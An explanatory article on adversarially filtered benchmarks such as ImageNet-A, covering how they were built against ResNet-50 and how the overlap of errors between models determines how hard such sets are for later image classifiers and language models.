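# Test sets filtered against a single model, and how hard they are for later models

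## What does it mean to filter a test set against one model?

Researchers usually measure an AI model by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to distinguish them, and researchers need harder questions. One simple way to find them is to collect many candidate questions, run an existing model on them, and discard the ones it answers correctly. The remaining questions are hard for that model, though not necessarily for others.

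Adversarial filtering means building a test set by removing items from a pool of candidates when a chosen model, called the filter model, answers them correctly or when they are easy for it. The pool is the full collection before any removal, and the items that remain are the kept set, which becomes the test.

The best-known kept set in computer vision is ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by discarding every photograph that the image classifier ResNet-50 could recognise.

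### ImageNet, top-1 accuracy and ResNet-50

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, organised by WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. They ran a yearly competition on a fixed subset, which is what researchers usually mean by "ImageNet". It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers found candidate photographs by typing class names into search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph showed the object. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows other things.

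A classifier uses an image's pixels to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose labelled class gets the highest probability. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images whose labelled class is not among the five most probable. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 2.25 percent in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5 percent for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification track.

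He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They had found that past a certain depth, adding layers to a network made it worse, even on the images it was trained on. Their remedy was the shortcut connection, which carries a signal around a few layers and adds it to their output, so that those layers need only learn a correction to it. Shortcuts let them train networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers. The 50-layer version had a top-1 error of 22.85 percent on the validation images, or roughly 11,400 mistakes in 50,000.

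That figure was measured with ten-crop testing. The tester cuts ten overlapping squares from the photograph (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each) and averages the network's predictions over them. Averaging helps because a network's answer can change with the framing. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which describes that year's winning entry, using ten crops instead of one lowered a single network's top-5 error from 10.07 to 9.15 percent. ImageNet-A uses the same ten crops for a different purpose.

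### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and his co-authors started by cutting ImageNet's 1,000 classes down to 200. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is a minor error. They wanted classes where mistakes would be egregious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle. They also dropped rare classes, classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), abstract classes ("spiral"), classes that tend to be backdrops ("valley"), and overlapping classes such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house". If anything, these choices make the task easier. Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90 percent or more of the standard ImageNet test images in these 200 classes, so the difficulty of ImageNet-A has to come from the photographs.

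The photographs came from outside ImageNet. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the co-authors, lists sources including iNaturalist (a site where users upload and identify wildlife), the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The original ImageNet test set had so few images that some classes would have had none left after the first round of filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues had another reason to rely on labels and tags supplied by users. Search engines rank pictures with neural networks, so pictures that such networks handle badly would tend not to turn up. (DuckDuckGo's presence on the list suggests that they did not always avoid search engines.) The pool therefore differs from the standard test set in where its pictures come from, even before filtering.

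The researchers filtered the images with two ResNet-50s, both trained on the full 1,000 classes. They trained one further on only the 200 chosen classes and left the other unchanged, ignoring its outputs for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every image. The researchers removed an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence.

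This is much stricter than requiring ResNet-50 to get the image wrong. Normal ten-crop testing combines the crops into one answer, which can be wrong even if one crop is classified correctly. Here, one correct crop out of twenty was enough to remove the image. The confidence rule also removes near misses. If a network gives a photograph of a dragonfly 40 percent for "beetle" and 30 percent for "dragonfly", it makes an error, but the true answer is a close second. The researchers wanted errors in which the true answer got very little probability.

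For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 images from iNaturalist. A basic filter with ResNet-50 left 8,925 of them, about 11 percent.

The team then limited each type of mistake, meaning a particular true class taken for a particular wrong one, to 15 images in a shortlist. Some mistakes, such as those involving Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others, and without a limit a handful of them would have filled the set. The shortlist held 1,452 dragonfly images. If the limit worked as described, those images must include at least 97 different wrong answers, since 96 at 15 images each would give only 1,440. The model classified one of the dragonflies in the paper as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.

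The researchers picked 80 of the 1,452 by hand, roughly one in a thousand of the images they had downloaded. They say that hundreds more would have been suitable. Graduate students did the labelling over several months and, as Basart recounts, memorised the classes so that they would notice when a picture contained more than one. An image counted as high-quality if it showed a recognisable instance of a single class. ImageNet-A is therefore not a random sample of ResNet-50's mistakes, because the people who chose the images were looking for clear pictures. The full set has 7,500 images across 200 classes, an average of 37 or 38 per class.

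The same team built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that ResNet-50 assigned to one of them with high confidence. The set tests whether a classifier can flag images that fit none of its classes.

### Why filter, and why with ResNet-50?

In 2019 Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons for building such a test set. First, accuracy on ImageNet had levelled off, and its test pictures tended to be simple close-ups, so a high score was weak evidence of how well a model would handle harder scenes. The second reason was security. Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, dealt with tiny computed changes to the pixels. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't need such changes if the classifier already gets plenty of unaltered photographs wrong. They therefore called their images "natural adversarial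 examples".

When Hendrycks and colleagues presented the work at the CVPR vision conference in 2021, the emphasis had moved to spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer but have nothing to do with it. Cows tend to stand on grass, for example, so a network can score well on cows by recognising pasture. Filtering a pool of cow photographs with such a network removes the cows on grass, because the network classifies them correctly, but is more likely to keep a cow on a beach. Much of the appeal of this kind of filter is that no one needs to know the cue beforehand. However, it removes only the cues that the filter model uses.

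*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that texts chosen for their difficulty ranked models more reliably than texts chosen at random, which is one reason to want hard items in a test set.

The researchers chose ResNet-50 largely for convenience. It was widely used and reasonably accurate, and they ran two copies of it "in order to have a small ensemble". The procedure doesn't require that particular network, but the resulting test set is a test of image classifiers in general only if other classifiers share ResNet-50's failures. The researchers held that they do, and reported very low scores for other classifiers of the time.

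### Easy items, failures and trick questions

The term "adversarial" covers at least three ways of building a test set, and the filter model's position differs considerably between them.

The mildest recipe removes the easy items and leaves the rest, including many that the filter model can still get right. AFLite, the standard algorithm of this type, made its debut in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning. An earlier method had needed a surplus of candidate items and a freshly trained model in every round; AFLite was meant to do without either. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out the steps. A large model first turns every item into a list of numbers, its features. The algorithm then splits the items at random into a training part and a held-out part, trains a simple classifier on the features of the first, and records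 its predictions on the second. It repeats this with many different splits. Each item ends up with a predictability score:

predictability = correct held-out predictions ÷ all held-out predictions

An item that the simple classifiers got right in nine of its ten held-out appearances scores 0.9. The algorithm deletes a batch of the highest-scoring items above a fixed threshold, then repeats the process on the rest. It stops when the set reaches its target size or too few items remain above the threshold.

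Le Bras and colleagues applied this filtering to ImageNet itself, using features from the network EfficientNet-B7, and stopped when 40 percent of the images were left. The remaining images of monarch butterflies were varied and included a cocoon, while the removed ones looked much alike. EfficientNet-B7's top-1 accuracy fell from 84.4 to 63.5 percent after the filtering, still far above zero.

ImageNet-A uses the harsher method, which keeps only the images that the filtering models got wrong. Basart contrasts this with earlier filtering in language research, which removed only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A selects only the hardest. Because the two ResNet-50s that did the filtering get every kept image wrong by design, their score on the set doesn't measure how good they are. EfficientNet-B7's score of 63.5 percent does partly reflect its ability, though the filtering lowered that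 score too.

*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge the behaviour of AI agents, used three small models to sort its items into easy, medium and hard. It then took its items mainly from the medium group, reasoning that items can be too hard, as well as too easy, to show differences between models.

The third recipe, adversarial collection, does not need a ready-made pool. People write or find new items while a model answers, and the items it gets wrong go into the test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate approach from filtering, and gives Adversarial NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and AdversarialQA (answering questions) as examples. The separation seems right, because whoever took a photograph on iNaturalist did not have ResNet-50 in mind,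 whereas a person writing trick questions against a live model can learn from each attempt what it gets wrong and target the same weakness again. The model then influences both how the items are written and which ones are selected.

Any of these methods can be used once or repeatedly. ImageNet-A was filtered once, against a network design from 2015, and its pictures have stayed the same as newer models have been tested on it. Dynamic re-collection instead repeats the collection in rounds, each against a newer model, so that the test keeps up with the models it measures. Adversarial NLI, for example, has three rounds. The drawback is that scores from different rounds are scores on different tests, whereas a fixed set can be used to test a model from 2019 and a model from this year on the same questions.

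A test set filtered against one model may not be equally fair to that model and a later one. Suppose a recent model classifies most of ImageNet-A correctly. Some of its very large lead over ResNet-50 may well reflect better vision. For example, it might recognise a dragonfly next to a yellow shovel because it has learned more about what dragonflies look like. But some of the lead may come from the filtering, because the researchers removed the images ResNet-50 classified correctly and did not do the same for the recent model. A network no more skilled than ResNet-50 would have the same advantage if it made somewhat different mistakes. The score alone doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each source.

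## How high can a new model score without being better than the filter model?

A new model can in principle score 100 percent without being better than the filter model. Suppose filter model A gets 760 of a pool of 1,000 images right, and the 240 it gets wrong are kept as the test set. A new model, B, also gets 760 of the 1,000 right, but all of its failures could be among the images that the filter removed. B would then get every kept image right and A would get none, although the two are equally accurate on the pool.

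Real models don't come close to this, because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for others too. A new model's score depends on how much its errors overlap with A's.

### The formula and its limits

Write a for A's accuracy on the pool and b for B's. A's failures make up a share 1 − a of the pool, and B gains a point on them wherever it is right and A is wrong:

B's score on A's failures = P(B right and A wrong) ÷ (1 − a)

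P stands for a share of the whole pool. The error overlap is the share of A's errors that B also makes, so B's score on the filtered set is one minus the error overlap.

The two accuracies limit B's score on the kept set but don't determine it. The score is lowest when B's right answers overlap with A's as much as possible. If B is no more accurate than A, this lowest score can be zero. If B is more accurate, it has more right answers than A, and the extra ones must fall on questions A got wrong. The score is highest when as many of B's right answers as possible fall on questions A got wrong.

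lowest possible score = max(0, b − a) ÷ (1 − a)

highest possible score = min(1, b ÷ (1 − a))

With 1,000 images and a = 0.76, the possibilities look like this:

| B's accuracy on the pool | How the errors fall | Both right | Only B right | B's score on A's 240 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | identical errors | 760 | 0 | 0% |
| 76% | mostly shared errors | 700 | 60 | 25% |
| 76% | independent errors | about 578 | about 182 | 76% |
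| 76% | no shared errors | 520 | 240 | 100% |
| 85% | as many shared errors as possible | 760 | 90 | 37.5% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the new model is as likely to be right on the questions the filter model failed as on other questions, so filtering hasn't made the test any harder for it.

In the last row, accuracy on the pool rises from 76 to 85 percent, which means getting 90 more images right. That is nine points on the pool of 1,000, but 37.5 points on the kept set of 240 if all 90 images are in it. Each point gained on the pool is then worth about four on the kept set.

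A stricter filter magnifies gains even more. ImageNet-A's filter removed about 89 percent of the images in Hendrycks and colleagues' dragonfly pool, and that share replaces a in the formula for the lowest score. A new model that is right on 89 percent of the pool or less could still score zero on the images that remain. At 95 percent, it must score at least 54 percent on them, and each further point on the pool raises that minimum by nine points. This is one reason to expect a bend in a plot of ImageNet-A scores against ordinary accuracy.

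Rearranging the formula splits B's score into two parts:

B's score = (b − a) ÷ (1 − a) + P(A right and B wrong) ÷ (1 − a)

The b − a part of the score comes from B's higher accuracy. The rest comes from swaps, where B fails on an image that A gets right but makes up for it on one that A gets wrong. Suppose the 85 percent model fails on 30 images that A gets right. To still reach 85 percent on the pool, it must get 120 of A's failures right instead of 90, which raises its score on the kept set to 50 percent. The 30 losses and the 30 extra gains cancel out on the pool, but only the gains affect the score on the kept set, because the filter removed every image that A got right.

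A later model's score can therefore have three sources. B may be more accurate than A. Or it may be no more accurate but make different mistakes. Some of A's failures may also have been bad luck, in which case even A would get those questions right on another try.

### Failures that vanish on a second try

Bad luck is the easiest of these to isolate, because it raises the score of a model that hasn't changed. If a model solves each of 100 questions about 30 percent of the time and never solves another 100, filtering on one attempt removes about 30 questions and keeps about 170. On a second attempt, the same model solves about 21 of those 170, or 12 percent, though it solved none of them during filtering. Its score on the full 200 would be only 15 percent.

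The filter model scores higher when retested on the questions it failed, because it failed some of them by chance. This effect is called regression to the mean, and repeated filtering reduces it. If the test keeps only questions that the model fails ten times in a row, about three of the solvable questions remain, and the model scores below 1 percent on its next attempt.

The example assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on another. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested something close to this assumption on language models. Answers drawn independently from a single model showed no detectable tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together, but this tendency did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A benchmark builder who filters in a single run may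 therefore be selecting questions partly because of that run's seed or worked examples.

A trained image classifier such as a ResNet-50 gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so it always scores zero on a test set made of its own failures. But training starts from random numbers, so a second ResNet-50 trained by the same recipe makes somewhat different mistakes and can score above zero on that set by luck.

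*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starts. The reference network has 76.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet and the retrained one has 76.2 percent. Exactly one of the two is right on 8.5 percent of the images. Because their accuracies are nearly equal, the retrained network is the one that is right on about half of those, or roughly 4 percent of all images. The reference network fails on 23.5 percent of the images, so the retrained network would score about 17 percent on a test set of those failures, despite being no more accurate overall.

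A new model that is no better than the filter model should score much lower on ImageNet-A, because one correct answer in twenty tries was enough to remove a photograph. The tries were not independent, since all ten framings came from the same photograph and the two ResNet-50s share most of their training. Still, an image that ResNet-50 only just gets wrong is unlikely to survive the filter. DenseNet-121, another standard classifier, would score about 21 percent on the reference network's ordinary failures, going by the figures in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' appendix. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it scored about 2 percent on ImageNet-A. The photographs and classes also differ, so the stricter filter can't explain the whole gap, but one would expect it to lower the score.

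### How alike are the errors of image classifiers?

How often two models agree is a poor guide to how well one will score on the other's failures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers who are each 95 percent accurate must both be right or both be wrong on at least 90 percent of items, even if they never make the same error. In that case, each would score 100 percent on the items the other gets wrong.

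Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If models A and B have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is called chance agreement. A κ of 0 means the errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they coincide completely. When the two models are equally accurate, B's score on the questions A fails is a × (1 − κ).

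One study tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks and a number of people on altered pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The networks' errors were more alike than the people's. Agreement between errors, measured by κ, was highest for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, at 0.793, although their designs are quite different. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, people averaged 0.331 with one another but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. If models A and B each classify 76 percent of a pool correctly, B's score on the images A gets wrong would be 16 percent at a κ of 0.793, 51 percent at 0.331, and 71 percent at 0.068. These conversions are only illustrations, because ordinary photographs may give different values, but they show that a classifier with human-like errors could score far above standard networks on the images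 ResNet-50 gets wrong without being more accurate than ResNet-50 overall.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers in pairs on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. At that rate of agreement, two models that both had the group's average accuracy of 75.6 percent would each score about 31 percent on the images the other got wrong. The true figure for evenly matched pairs is probably lower, because the 66 models ranged from weak to strong, and a difference in accuracy itself causes disagreement.

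*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) measures the swaps directly. Its "dominance probability" is the share of images that the less accurate model of a pair gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If this is zero for every pair, the paper calls the models ordered, meaning that each model gets right everything the weaker ones do. A more accurate model then gets exactly the lowest possible score on the kept set, and that score reflects only its extra accuracy over the filter model. The 66 classifiers were close to ordered, with every pair below 0.09 and 76 percent of pairs below 0.05. In the example with 1,000 images, a value of 0.05 would raise the score of an 85 percent model from 37.5 to about 58 percent, and a model no better than A would score about 21 percent.

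Among the standard classifiers of the 2010s, then, swaps were a real but modest part of the score. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then studied how errors change as models differ more in how they were made. They sorted 82 models by how they differed from the reference ResNet-50: a new random start, different training settings, a different architecture, a different training objective, or different training data. At each step, the models' errors differed more from the reference model's. The table below gives their figures for a selection of models, and its last two columns apply the formula with a = 76.5 percent.

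| Model | Main difference from the reference ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Score on ResNet-50's failures | Part due to higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | new random start | 76.2% | 17% | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | architecture | 76.9% | 25% | 2 |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 74.6% | 27% | 0 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | web images with captions | 76.6% | 46% | 0 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | web images with captions | 75.5% | 47% | 0 |
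| BiT-JFT | Google's JFT photographs | 65.6% | 35% | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | architecture | 80.9% | 34% | 19 |
| CLIP-L, fitted to ImageNet | web images with captions | 85.0% | 53% | 36 |
| MPL | JFT photographs | 90.2% | 66% | 58 |

Zero-shot ALIGN, which classifies ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet's labels, is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 but would still get almost half of ResNet-50's failures right. On a set filtered against ALIGN instead, ALIGN would score zero and ResNet-50 about 49 percent.

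BiT-JFT is eleven points less accurate than ResNet-50 on the pool, but it would score twice as high as a retrained ResNet-50 on the images ResNet-50 gets wrong. BiT-JFT learned a different list of classes, so the researchers had to map its answers to ImageNet's classes. Some of its errors on the pool may come from flaws in that mapping, so its accuracy may understate how well it recognises things.

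MPL's 66 percent means something quite different from ALIGN's 47, because MPL's 90.2 percent accuracy guaranteed it at least 58 percent on these failures, whatever mistakes it made. Swaps hardly affect the score of a model that far ahead. They matter most for models close to the filter model in accuracy, where a difference of a few points on a leaderboard tends to get the most attention.

Another way to look for different errors is to test models on images that all standard classifiers get wrong. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) picked out the 4.8 percent of ImageNet test images that no model in a large collection of standard classifiers got right. Those classifiers score zero on these images by construction, as the models in a filtering panel do on the images they were used to select. A BiT model pretrained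 on JFT and stopped partway through fine-tuning on ImageNet got 10 percent of them right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8 percent. The researchers inspected the 237 images that BiT got right and found no pattern. Any new network would get a few such images right by luck, so the 10 percent is not all distinctive skill. But both models also had higher dominance probabilities than the standard classifiers. Andreassen and colleagues concluded that images have the same order of difficulty for all standard classifiers, with better models getting further along it, and a different order for models with broader training.

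How much two models' errors overlap also depends on what is in the pool. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a smaller CLIP model did relatively well on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did relatively well on animals and other natural subjects. Their errors would therefore overlap differently on a pool of kitchenware than on a pool of dragonflies.

### How alike are the errors of language models?

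The most direct recent figures come from *FinGREAT* (2026), a test in which language models classify passages from financial documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra were equally accurate on its 483 passages. At least one of them misclassified 43 passages, and both misclassified 27, so each misclassified 35. Each model got eight of the other's 35 right, and would therefore score 23 percent on a set filtered against the other. Eight passages is a small sample, but independent errors would have given about 93 percent. These two models from rival companies overlapped in their errors about as much as ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test.

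Many studies of "correlated errors" in language models measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls this "error agreement" and distinguishes it from "joint failure", which is the share of questions missed by at least one model that both miss. Joint failure is the relevant measure for a kept set, because a wrong answer scores zero whether or not it matches the filter model's.

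The best-known figures on error agreement come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 percent for random choice, and 42 percent on the second, compared with about 13 percent. Agreement was higher for pairs from the same developer, and higher again when both models were accurate overall.

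High agreement on wrong answers doesn't mean that models fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best model scored 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. So at least one weaker model correctly answered about 83 percent of the questions the best model missed. Even allowing for lucky guesses among the 14 weaker models, their correct answers were far from being a subset of the best model's.

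Error agreement does give some evidence about luck, though. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time on its next attempt, and its wrong guesses will be scattered. If failing models keep choosing the same wrong option, fewer of the failures are guesses, and fewer should vanish on a retest. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that a new model from the filter model's own developer should gain less from swaps than another developer's model would. An extreme case of agreement in their data is a pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 percent of all the questions. Filtering against one would presumably lower the other's score almost as much.

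Ali looked for groups of questions that language models tend to get right or wrong together, which would suggest shared gaps in knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A test filtered with such a model would keep too many questions whose correct letter the model rarely picks. A new model without that bias would then gain points unrelated to knowledge. Shuffling the options and filtering again would remove most of this advantage.

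In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined whether models' errors are converging. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as κ but also accounts for which wrong answer a model favours and how confident it is. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option and adds up the products. It then averages these sums across questions and corrects for chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Because CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, some of the rise could come from models choosing the same wrong option more often rather than failing on more of the same questions. However, the trend also appeared with other similarity measures.

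If this finding holds, a set filtered against a leading language model should be nearly as hard for its closest rivals, and swaps should account for less of their scores than among weaker models. The finding is weaker evidence about a strong new model on a set filtered against a weak old one, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. In that case, the gap in accuracy alone can guarantee a high score. If the filter model got 40 percent of the pool right and the new model gets 90 percent, the new model must score at least 83 percent on the kept set, however similar their errors are.

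## Were the images hard for every model, or only for ResNet-50?

The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A score about zero on it by construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested more than two dozen other networks, all from 2021 or earlier. Most scored below 10 percent on ImageNet-A, although classifiers of that period got about 90 percent or more right on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The team estimated that its graduate students got about 90 percent of the ImageNet-A photographs right.

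The table below pairs some of these scores with ordinary accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) measured in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The pairing is approximate because the two teams may have used different trained copies of the same architecture.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A score |
|---|---|---|
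| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.77% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 2.63% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 76.1% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 4.72% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 79.3% | 10.2% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet accuracy rises by almost 20 points, but the ImageNet-A score rises by less than half a point. That score starts to rise noticeably only with models later than ResNet-50.

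### A second ResNet-50 does hardly better

The newly trained ResNet-50 has the same design as the filtering networks but different weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues found that a standard ready-trained ResNet-50 scored 0.21 percent on ImageNet-A. Guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5 percent, which suggests that this model's weights are the same as a filtering network's, or close to them. Retraining therefore raised accuracy by about two percentage points, out of the roughly 90 that separate ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs, so most of the difficulty did not come from accidents in one set of weights.

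The strictness of the filter explains part of this. Based on figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, a retrained copy would correctly classify about 17 percent of the ordinary ImageNet images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Many of these are presumably near misses, which slightly different weights can correct. But the ten-crop rule and the 15 percent confidence limit had removed most of the near misses before anyone tested the new copy. The 2.17 percent is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50's worst failures do not depend on one set of weights, but we should not expect all of its failures to carry over as completely.

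The failures also carried over to other designs, including weaker ones. AlexNet and VGG-16, whose designs are quite different from ResNet-50's, recognised almost none of the photographs that ResNet-50 could not. This was not certain in advance, because a weaker model does not always fail where a stronger one does. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a case from language research in which GPT-1 did not reliably fail on questions that BERT, a stronger early model, had answered wrongly.

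Weak evidence suggests that networks similar to ResNet-50 are at a disadvantage. VGG-16 scores slightly higher than the new ResNet-50 despite being 4.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and AlexNet beats ResNet-18 (1.77 to 1.15 percent) despite being 13 points less accurate. Both leads are under one point, though, and other differences between the networks could explain them.

### What raised the scores

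Hendrycks and colleagues next tried to make networks better at classifying these photographs. In one attempt, they first trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scene pictures, because earlier work had found that scene classifiers develop different internal detectors, which might lead to different mistakes. After further training on ImageNet, the network scored 1.56 percent, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50.

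They also trained the ordinary copy on four-fifths of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining fifth, where it still scored below 2 percent. The training portion had only about 30 photographs per class, so this is a weak test of what more such data could do. But the result suggests that the photographs share no simple trick that a network could learn from a few thousand examples.

Changing the training pictures helped a little. The best of these changes was CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another and scored 7.3 percent. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny computed changes to pixels, lowered the score to 1.68 percent. Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, raised a ResNet-50's score to 11.41 percent.

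New designs raised the score more. Res2Net-50, which replaces ResNet-50's building blocks with newer ones, reached 14.59 percent, and the larger Res2Net-152 reached 22.4 percent. DeiT-base scored highest, at 28.2 percent. DeiT is a vision transformer, a design without the convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture) that all the other networks use. It was also trained on heavily altered pictures, so the design may not explain the whole improvement.

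Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers have "shared weaknesses" and that better architectures were a promising way to overcome them. However, newer designs also tend to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a higher ImageNet-A score may reflect general improvement rather than special resistance to hard photographs. Taori and colleagues tried to distinguish between these two explanations.

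### Effective robustness and the knee

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to study distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A shifted test set might contain photographs from another source or blurred versions of the original photographs.

They give an example of why a raw score on a shifted set can mislead. One model has 80 percent accuracy on the standard set and 75 percent on the shifted one. A second has 90 percent and 76 percent. The second has the higher shifted score, but it loses 14 points to the shift where the first loses only five. To take account of this, they define a model's effective robustness as:

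effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with a given ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtained it by fitting a straight line through 78 standard models, which had trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without techniques aimed at robustness. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on the shifted set than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

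On most unfiltered sets, a line relating ordinary accuracy to a model's score fitted well. For standard models, the fit was almost perfect (r² = 1.00 after rounding) on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's test photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings, r² was 0.95. New architectures mostly moved models along these lines rather than above them, which counts against attributing a newer architecture's higher score to a special kind of robustness.

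On ImageNet-A, by contrast, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5 percent chance level. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this change in slope a "knee".

The gap on ImageNetV2 closed far more slowly. Mania and Sra report that the 66 models in the original ImageNetV2 study lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new photographs. The most accurate model Taori and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), scored 88.3 percent on the original test set. From the trend line, its expected loss on ImageNetV2 was 8.6 points. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, which gives it an effective robustness of 1.1 points, and its training used 300 million extra images.

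Among older networks, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on ObjectNet but worse on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues measured ObjectNet scores of 14 percent for AlexNet and 36 percent for ResNet-50, a gain of about one point for each point gained on ImageNet. The ImageNet-A score falls from 1.75 percent for AlexNet to 0.21 percent for ResNet-50.

From these results, Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift, by which they seem to mean one that is harder for later models to overcome. They pointed to a similar case in language, the commonsense test SWAG, which a new model largely mastered within months. ImageNet-A did stay very hard in the sense that most classifiers got most of its photographs wrong. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested 962 models for *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, and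 801 scored below 30 percent on it.

### Where does the bend fall?

Taori and colleagues fitted one line to the models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it, so the bend where the lines meet was fixed at that accuracy rather than estimated. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) follows the same procedure. The baseline for measuring effective robustness on ImageNet-A therefore depends on which network was used to filter the images.

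As models become more accurate than ResNet-50, their scores on the filtered images seem to rise slowly at first and steeply only later. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, whose ordinary accuracy is one to two points higher than ResNet-50's, score 5 and 6 percent. Among Peychev and colleagues' 962 models, many with ordinary accuracy below 80 percent still scored close to zero, but scores climbed rapidly once ordinary accuracy passed 80 percent.

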